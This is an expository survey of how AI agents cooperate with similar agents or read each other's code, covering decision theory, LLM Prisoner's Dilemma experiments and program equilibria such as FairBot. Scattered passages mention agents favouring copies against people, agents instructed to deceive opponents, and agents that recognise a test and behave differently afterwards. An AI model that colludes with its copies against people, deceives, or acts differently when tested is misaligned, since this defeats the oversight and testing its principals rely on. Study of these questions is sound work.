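Larger noise need not prevent cooperation. If the noise were ten times as large, thresholds ten times as high would have exactly the same effect. But full cooperation requires the noise to have an upper limit. Otherwise, only agents that cooperate unconditionally would always cooperate, and either principal could gain by replacing such an agent with one that defects.

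Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, the principals can reach any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. A measure with only two values, 0 and 1, is enough. Agents that read each other's full code can reach the same range of outcomes, but they need far more information.

Such a wide range could leave the principals unsure which equilibrium to choose, as in repeated games. A natural measure of difference reduces this problem. Suppose the measure treats both policies alike, gives its lowest values to exact copies, and lets any policy make itself look thoroughly different. Then, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, the best equilibrium gives both principals the same payoff, because a principal who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the principals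 have to expect cooperation from each other.

#### Can training find these equilibria?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating was itself a complicated task. Each network scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns improving their responses to each other. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, and none of the 26 runs left both networks better off than mutual defection would have. Cooperating only with similar policies is worthwhile if the other network already does so, but neither network did at the start.

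The researchers then had each network practice against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. After this practice, 26 of 28 pairs kept some cooperation when they trained against each other. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from defection to cooperation.

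The networks cooperated almost fully right after the practice, so further training removed much of what they had learned. The practice opponents were also unrealistic. A network that can tell its copy from a random network may still mistake a network trained to exploit it for its copy. The experiment shows that these equilibria can survive training with some help, but developers can't count on agents to find them unaided.

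### Which learning methods cooperate with a copy?

Most developers choose a training method for their agents rather than a decision theory, and the trained agent may then behave as if it followed one theory or the other.

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Both cooperate with probability x, and each makes its own random choices. The agent gets 3x on average when it cooperates and 1 + 3x when it defects. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from experience and moves towards the action with the higher value. Defecting always has an average payoff 1 higher, so the agent learns to defect, as CDT recommends.

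Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that if an agent trained with methods of this kind settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be the best available, given that the agent is following the policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. When the opponent uses the same policy, a ratifiable policy is the same as a Nash equilibrium. In some problems the agent never settles on a policy.

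By contrast, a method that scores whole policies instead of single actions learns to cooperate, as EDT recommends. An agent that cooperates with probability x against a copy that always makes the same choice gets 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average, which is highest when x is 1. Bell and colleagues cite several earlier learning methods that do this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

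The details of training can matter as much as the method. If the two copies also shared their random numbers, they would always act alike. Each would then get a payoff of 3 after cooperating and 1 after defecting, and would learn to cooperate through Q-learning.

Bell and colleagues illustrate the difference between judging actions and judging policies with a self-driving car. A developer could test the car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers can't tell which way the car is driving that day, careful driving may look better. But once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that these cars always give way and start to cut in front of them. The test measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the disadvantage of being known to drive carefully.

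An agent's behaviour is harder to predict if it learns from someone else's judgement. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise the score an overseer gives them, and found that they may follow either their own decision theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation. Language models also learn from what people have written about these problems, so only experiments can show how they treat their copies.

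### Correlation and control

The main objection to cooperating with a copy is still Nagel's, that correlation isn't influence. People who visit doctors are more likely to be ill, but avoiding doctors won't make you healthier. Critics say that an agent that cooperates is likewise only getting good news about its copy, whose choice it can't affect. Supporters of EDT answer that once you know your symptoms, deciding to see a doctor tells you nothing more about your health, whereas an agent may have no way to learn its copy's choice except by making its own.

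The objection is much weaker for someone who designs both agents. If you write one program that will run in both places, your choice causes both agents' choices. Each agent earns you 3 if the program cooperates with its copies and 1 if it defects. Under CDT, you should therefore write the cooperative program, even though an agent that followed CDT would defect once it was in the game. So you can decide how to build such agents without settling which theory is right.

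This reply applies only to what one person controls. Suppose two customers use the same model, which its developer has trained to cooperate with its copies. The developer controls the model, but each customer writes the instructions for one agent. A customer who tells their agent to defect gets 4 instead of 3, as long as the other agent still takes that agent for a copy and cooperates. If both customers do this, they get 1 each. The customers therefore face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the developer can block such instructions or each agent can detect that the other's instructions have changed.

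## Whether language models cooperate with models like themselves

Kundu and colleagues tested how language models treat opponents similar to themselves. Before a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar its opponent was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

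The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent had the same aim and could see the same score. They used made-up scores at this stage, and asked the model for its probability of cooperating ten times at each score level.

The researchers had to rewrite the instructions several times. When told only that "you are X% similar to your opponent", some models took this to mean a general likeness in style or values, while others took it to mean a chance that the two answers would be correlated. The final version defined similarity as how closely the two agents match in the way they reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem.

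### From defection to cooperation

Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o had defected. With a score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) moved steadily from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. All six reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Of the other three, GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, drifting slowly towards cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score approached 100%.

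Kundu and colleagues used another model to search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was prominent in every model's reasoning, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Hofstadter's superrational argument became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models seem to have cooperated largely because they thought cooperating would earn them more.

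Many of them worked out expected payoffs. At 40% similarity, for example, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy its choice with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, so it defected, noting that it would cooperate above 50%. This is the b reading of similarity, starting from mutual defection. A few models instead assumed that if the other agent didn't match their choice, it would do the opposite. This is the p reading, which raises the threshold for cooperating to 75% with these payoffs. Claude once reasoned this way at 80% similarity, where cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

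At 100% similarity, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini used this to argue for defecting instead. They said that because both agents reason identically, both will see that defecting is dominant and defect. A model that argues this way settles its own choice first and uses the similarity only to predict that its copy will do the same, so more similarity makes it more confident that the copy will defect.

Claude doesn't seem to hold this view firmly. When the researchers told it which test the similarity score came from, its cooperation rose with the score and was generally high at scores of 60% or more.

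### Calculation or suggestion?

A model might cooperate simply because "similar" sounds friendly. To check, Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10, which shouldn't matter, made no real difference. They also made mutual cooperation more valuable, which in theory lowers the threshold from 50% to 20% in one version and to 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did switch at lower scores, and cooperated almost fully once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when it had more time to reason, as it would if it were calculating.

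But the wording also mattered. Telling a model that its opponent is 20% different should have the same effect as telling it that they are 80% similar, and for Gemini it did. When the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity, Gemma cooperated only when it was 0%, and Claude defected at every level.

The models also did worse in harder games. In a three-player public goods game, where the threshold is also 50%, only Gemini contributed at high rates at 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether.

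Results were also mixed in the Traveler's Dilemma, the game closest to the quality-choice example. Gemini responded to similarity much as before. Gemma chose the highest number only when the similarity score was 100%, and did so about 60% of the time. DeepSeek mostly chose low numbers even at 100%, where the case for a high number is strongest. So most of these models did not reliably stop undercutting a similar partner.

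### Same model or same reasoning?

An agent might favour its copies out of something like loyalty, or because it expects them to choose as it does. The difference matters because loyalty could lead agents to side with their copies against people and other systems even when they gained nothing by it.

The evidence suggests that a model's cooperation depends more on whether the other player would reason the same way than on whether it is the same model. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They varied separately whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. When the other player's choices would match their own, models cooperated as much with a different model as with a copy.

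*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that models contributed different amounts in a repeated public goods game when told they were playing against their own model, identified by name, instead of "another AI agent". This result doesn't conflict with Za and colleagues' explanation, because a name may change what a model expects the other player to do.

In practice, agents may have to judge their similarity for themselves. Meulemans and colleagues gave agents built on language models a record of past play and let them infer how alike they were. Agents that planned their moves as well as they could consistently settled on cooperation. Some records showed earlier games between the two agents, so a cooperative agent might have been reciprocating. Others showed how each agent had played against the same third parties, so neither agent had any earlier cooperation from the other to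 reciprocate. Such a record is also harder to misread than a single percentage, because an agent can see whether the other's choices resemble its own in situations like the present one.

### Scores that mean nothing

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models would check that a score was relevant. They told the models that both agents had taken a particular test and that the score came from their answers. The tests ranged from moral dilemmas to a career questionnaire, with items such as how much you would like to drive a bus. In two other tests, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice and assigned the results to each agent, regardless of the agent's answers.

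The instructions described each test and urged the models to think hard about how much it mattered, but the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from coins or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random results matched perfectly. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but couldn't be displayed. People can be superstitious in a similar way. In a 2004 experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

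This is a serious weakness in an agent that handles someone's money. If an opponent persuades the agent to trust a false score, the opponent can defect and get 3, while the agent's principal gets nothing.

#### Measuring similarity

Kundu and colleagues then measured the similarity of five of the models: Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma. They gave the models 150 questions from each of four tests and calculated similarity scores in two ways. The first score was usually how often two models gave the same answer. For the second, a model read another model's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and judged how similar the two models were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. In the table, an average payoff of 1 means every model defected, and 2 means every model cooperated.

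| Test behind the score | Payoff using agreement between answers | Payoff using models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

When scores were based on agreement about moral dilemmas, the models got nearly three-quarters of the possible gain from cooperation. The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested worked about as well, though with different models.

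On the exam questions, the results depended heavily on how similarity was measured. The models often gave different answers, so their agreement scores were low and they nearly always defected. But when they read one another's reasoning, they judged themselves similar and often cooperated. These judgements depended more on the model doing the judging than on the model being judged, and the models rated themselves less similar when they saw answers without explanations. They may have been responding to a shared style of explanation that has little to do with how they choose.

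Agreement between answers can also be misleading. One of the moral dilemmas is whether a lifeguard should rescue someone struggling in the water. Almost any two models will agree about that, even if they would choose differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Newcomb-like problems are much more relevant, since some are directly about playing against a copy, but scores based on them led to less cooperation.

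The average payoff can also be high when one model exploits the others. Suppose GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as it had with the made-up scores, while the other four models always cooperated. The average payoff would be 1.80, matching the best result in the experiment, which the models achieved by judging only one another's explanations on the personality test. But GPT-5.4 mini would get 3 from every game against another model, and its opponents would get 0. A good similarity measure would have shown the other models that GPT-5.4 mini was unlike them.

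### When copies need to act differently

Playing with a copy of itself helps an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can hurt it when the two players need to do different things, as the two self-driving cars do.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on both kinds of game. They told each model only that it was playing against the same model, and allowed no communication. A score of 0 meant the players did as well as in their worst symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy. The best joint outcome scored 1 and the worst scored −1.

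The commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna, also commercial, scored at least 0.86 in four kinds but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The eleven smaller open models often did well when both players gained by choosing the same option. When the players had to choose different options, several scored below −0.5, worse than if they had chosen at random, because both copies of the model kept making the same choice.

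Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing they share an identity helps models when they need to match and hurts them when they need to differ. The results fit that conclusion, but every model was told that it was facing its copy, so there was no control group. The copies might have clashed just as often without knowing. The middling scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma are even weaker evidence. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, two players who choose by tossing coins average 2 each, which is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation and would score 0.5. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they may not have been reasoning about their copies.

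The commercial models' success in choosing differently is also puzzling, because two copies with nothing to distinguish them should sometimes choose the same option. The models probably used some difference between the copies, such as which one was Player 1. If so, developers could help copies choose differently by giving each one its own number.

Groups were harder for the open models, which nearly always did worse than the equilibrium when two teams of two or three agents had three actions to choose from. The researchers did not test the two commercial models in groups because of the cost.

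#### Choosing a city

A larger experiment did include a comparison group. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked sixteen models and 301 people for simple answers, such as the name of any city in the world. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others got a reward for giving the same answer as another player, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two people, or two runs of the same model, gave the same answer:

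| Task | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

When any answer would do, the models' answers were already very similar, and even two different models gave the same answer 36% of the time. The models also responded to the rewards. When asked for any positive number, for example, they rarely chose 1, but when they were rewarded for matching, 79% of their answers were 1. Yet when they were rewarded for differing, they still gave the same answer nearly seven times as often as people did.

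In their written reasoning, the models often recognised that they needed an obscure answer but then chose the same one as their copies, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the clashes. They clashed less when the researchers had them write a long list and pick from it at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also helped, but it made the models worse at matching.

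Clashes like these could harm society. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI to screen the same job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each AI can concentrate on CVs or on reference letters, which are equally informative. If the AIs use different sources, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both use the same source and so make the same mistakes.

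Ballestero and colleagues also varied what they told the models about the other player. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy, or "another person", changed what it wrote about that player but had little effect on how often the two answers matched. In these games, at least, the copies' similarity mattered much more than whether they were told about it.

### Which decision theory do models favour?

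Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends, and others are about the model's own view of what an agent should do. One question is whether to cooperate with an exact copy that moves second but can't see the first move.

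Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend carries over to behaviour, stronger models should be more willing to cooperate with their copies. The experiments with similarity scores are inconclusive on this point. The two models that defected at 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are among their makers' smaller models, but Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, which are also small, cooperated.

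A model that rejects CDT might favour functional decision theory instead of EDT. Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of them are hard to interpret. On 13 of the other 17, functional decision theory and EDT give the same answer, so a preference for functional decision theory can't explain most of those 17 disagreements. The 16 hard-to-interpret questions probably made the model look less favourable to EDT than it is. Some ask whether an argument for one theory is sound, and a model can accept an argument for CDT without accepting CDT.

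Further training could reverse the trend. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each of the model's attempts by how well it would do against the other attempts, and reinforced those that beat the average. Defecting always scored higher than cooperating, so the model learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct when asked. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with little compute, and the effect of ordinary training may be much weaker. But developers who train many copies of a model together could make it less cooperative without meaning to.

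### From text games to real agents

Tests like these can show whether a model understands the argument for cooperating with a similar agent and will act on it when someone sets out the game clearly. An agent at work must also notice that it faces a cooperation problem, estimate the payoffs and judge how similar the other agent is to itself. It may also have instructions from its principal that the other agent can't see. A model that cooperates reliably when told "80% similar" might never think about similarity while negotiating a delivery contract.

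The results may also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that five models' behaviour in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed with the language of the instructions and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. Kundu and colleagues found that multiplying their payoffs made no real difference, but they tested only larger numbers. They also ran only ten repetitions, so if a model seems to cooperate half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

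Testing each model in a few games before using it would help predict its behaviour, but only partly. Za and colleagues built a method that predicts a model's choices in new scenarios from its behaviour in five to ten others. On average, it explained about half of the variation in those choices. When given the same instruction to be rational, some models became more cooperative and others less. A principal who adds such an instruction to make an agent more dependable could therefore make it either more or less cooperative.

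## Cooperation by reading each other's code

Reading the other agent's whole program gives an agent much better evidence of what the other will do than a similarity score does. Conitzer and Oesterheld show what this makes possible with their example of two charitable funds.

Each fund's $10,000 is worth 20,000 to both funds if it goes to the climate, or 30,000 to that fund alone if it goes to its own town's streets:

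| | Other fund gives to climate | Other fund cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives to climate** | 40,000, 40,000 | 20,000, 50,000 |
| **Cleans its streets** | 50,000, 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, giving to the climate is cooperating and cleaning the streets is defecting. Both funds defect, so they end up with 30,000 instead of 40,000.

Each fund is willing to give to the climate if the other does too, and open-source software lets each fund write that condition into its program.

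### From agents to their designers

It is hard to say how two agents that read each other's code should reason, because each is trying to predict the other. If each program starts by running the other, neither will ever finish.

A program game avoids this difficulty by treating the designers as the players. Each designer submits a program that receives the other program's text and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither designer can gain by submitting a different program. The study of such games is called open-source game theory.

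Like using similarity scores, analyzing the designers' choices avoids the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. But Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this approach assumes rational designers and doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself which program to use.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee described the idea in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later developed it.

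If both funds submit this program, both give to the climate and get 40,000. If one fund submits any other program, the other fund cleans its own streets, and the fund that switched can get at most 30,000. Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

It is also very fragile, because a single extra space makes both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities could write slightly different versions of this program and then defect against each other. The funds' full programs would almost certainly differ, since each needs code for its own town and causes. The funds could agree on a short shared program for this one decision, but they would have to settle its exact text in advance.

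### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for this proof in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem bound to get stuck. Each can prove that the other cooperates only by proving that the other will find a proof, which depends on what the first will do, and so on. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if some statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

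If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication from the text of the programs alone. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This can feel like a trick. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the argument behind the theorem, which uses a sentence that refers to itself:

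1. Write a sentence, S, which says: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both cooperate.
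4. That is exactly what S says, so steps 2 and 3 have proved S. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the other program will cooperate, so it can't be exploited as long as the formal system proves only true statements. A fund that submits a program that defects against FairBot therefore gets 30,000, and one that submits a program that cooperates gets at most 40,000. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, even if their code differs.

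The original FairBot could search forever for a proof. In 2019 Critch limited each proof to k characters and showed that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. Levine (2026) says in *Math for AI safety* that how large k must be is an open question. FairBot also cooperates only when it is easy enough to prove that the other program will cooperate. If a program's code is too tangled to analyse, FairBot may defect against it even though that program would have cooperated.

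### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program, ε-grounded FairBot, that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose both funds submit this program with an ε of 0.01. Fund 1's program will probably run Fund 2's, which will probably run Fund 1's, and so on. But each run has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. A chain therefore takes 1/0.01 = 100 runs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains take more than 500. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it ran, so both funds always end up cooperating.

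Now suppose one fund submits a program that always defects. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone), the defector gets 4 if the other program cooperates outright and 1 if it runs the simulation. The defector's expected payoff is

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

With an ε of 0.01 this is 1.03, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that cooperates with probability c has an expected payoff of 1 + 3ε + c(2 − 3ε), which is highest when it always cooperates (c = 1), provided ε is below 2/3. The program also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

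A designer who finds 100 runs too many can raise ε. At ε = 0.1, a chain takes 10 runs on average and a defector still gets only 1.3, but the program cooperates with defectors more often.

Oesterheld thinks simulating the other program takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. The simplest proof search tries every possible text in alphabetical order, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the search can use a different order, and that if both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But someone must already have found that proof, whereas a simulation requires only a working copy of the other program, which may be a neural network that nobody understands. The two approaches are compatible in that the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot and proof-based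 FairBots cooperate with each other.

### Which outcomes programs can reach

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games in 2004, much like the one for repeated games. Payoffs that the players could produce by each choosing an action, possibly at random, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. These payoffs include the lopsided 3.25 and 2.25 from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so designers who can read each other's programs still have to agree on which equilibrium they want.

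Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing the programs' texts, so these equilibria are as fragile as the exact-copy program. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of them programs could reach by simulating each other instead. With three players, each run of the original ε-grounded program may start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. The program also responds only to the last step of the simulated exchange.

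A three-player example shows why this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 points to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from either of them to the other. If Players 2 and 3 both share and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If Player 2 takes the 8 points instead, it gets 11, and Player 1 can reduce this only to 8, still more than it gets by sharing. Player 2 drops to 5 only if Player 3 also stops sharing. But then both players are taking points for themselves, and Player 1 can't work out which one started it if its program has access only to the last step.

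To solve this, each program first draws a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. It simulates all the players in those rounds and gives each simulated program fewer rounds than its own, so the process must end. It then responds to the whole imagined history as a player in a repeated game would. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. Without a shared source, they can still solve the three-player example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind cannot then reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

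### Friendly programs that defect

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with a program that seems friendlier. FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two trusting programs defect against each other if their proof searches are long enough, even though a trusting program never defects against a cooperator.

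The reason is again Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both trusting programs defect, each would find it and defect, and the theorem implies that such a proof therefore exists. Predicting defection is self-fulfilling for these programs because they act on a proof of defection, whereas predicting cooperation is self-fulfilling for FairBot because it acts on a proof of cooperation. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two FairBots would do, around 95% wrongly expected them to defect.

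Being better able to analyse the other side can therefore make cooperation worse. With a limit of 10 characters, two trusting programs would cooperate because neither could fit a proof within the limit. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well could likewise stop cooperating if they understood each other better. They recommend that institutions planning to reveal their inner workings first adopt a rule closer to FairBot's.

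In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) first proved what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program, for a formal system they designed. FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. The formal system treats the two words alike, so the programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

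Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. The program in the example defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues said that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But in logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the sentence it is looking for, and finding that proof makes it defect. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so with a long enough search the program defects against everyone. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and AI agents produced most of the 159,000 lines.

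If experts can misjudge a program of five or six lines, a company shouldn't rely on intuition to predict how its agent will treat another agent that can read it.

### Language models as readers and writers

#### Programs in Python

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests how well models can read strategies. The researchers took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and descriptive class names, and still 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

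An error rate of 12% would probably be low enough to deter defection. Suppose your agent cooperates whenever it judges the other program to be cooperative, and it is wrong 12% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With the usual payoffs, a defector would average 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.36, while a cooperator would average 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. However, nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool the models reading them. A defector that looked cooperative half the time would average 2.5, nearly as much as the cooperator.

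The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds of a game. The researchers repeated this process ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it would help.

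All three types did best when paired with an honest agent. The other two types exploited honest agents, but only moderately. In simulated competition between the three types in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their own payoff always took over.

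These results are limited evidence about the effects of reading code. The programs analysed each other's text most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules such as tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Such a rule works because each program played ten rounds, and it would be useless in the charitable funds' single decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's policies didn't settle on cooperation.

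#### Strategies in plain English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, by Michael Glass, used strategies written in English instead of code. Nine short documents each described a strategy for sharing a sum of money. In each round, one player, the dictator, read the other player's document and then either split the money equally or kept it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's document required. Every strategy played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

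| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the other would share with you | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always keep everything | 40.4 |

The other five strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 57.7. Conditional sharing did well partly because the scoring gave less weight to each extra dollar, so receiving a share raised a strategy's score about five times as much as giving one lowered it.

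When Mirror meets Mirror, its rule allows both to share or both to keep everything. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to settle a case like this, but here the model judging the strategies chose sharing. Two other models, one from a different company, each agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions. But relying on a model's tendency to choose sharing is less secure than relying on a proof. The result also comes from a setting where the documents were honest and the rules banned secret signals between strategies.

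Even strategies that favoured cooperation could clash. The coalition refused to share with Generous because Generous rewarded selfish players. A strategy called Chivalry refused to share with anyone who would take from Generous, so Chivalry and the coalition took from each other. When Glass simulated strong competition from 2,000 random starting mixes of strategies, Generous died out in about 80% of them. In the rest, Generous survived because Chivalry protected it. Strategies that can read each other's code can punish much smaller differences in behaviour, including differences over whom else to punish.

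### When the visible part isn't enough

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is a large neural network, even when the other side can read all of it. They suggest that the "programs" could instead be the instructions people write for a language model. If two customers use the same public model, their agents could exchange instructions, and each would know whether the other's customer had told it to defect.

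*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, as a neural network's does. Each agent's numbers can affect both agents' behaviour. Whether selfish learning leads to cooperation depends on how strongly an agent's numbers affect the other agent's behaviour compared with its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, your own cooperation lowers your payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3. An adjustment that makes you more cooperative benefits you if it makes the other player more than a third as much more cooperative. This is the same threshold as for similar agents. But the theory assumes that each agent responds to the other's numbers, and doesn't explain how to build agents that do so sensibly.

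Duclaux and colleagues proved that when each side sees only part of the other's program, and each designer can make a program do anything without changing that part, the equilibria without random choices have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides defect. Knowing which company made an agent doesn't help if its customer can secretly tell it to defect. Testing the agent's behaviour has the same weakness if the agent can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards.

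They also simulated what happens between these extremes. Eight programs received imperfect information about which program they faced, and more successful programs became more common. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the information removed. They also varied how confident a program had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it would cooperate:

| Confidence required | Transparency at which full cooperation begins |
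|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

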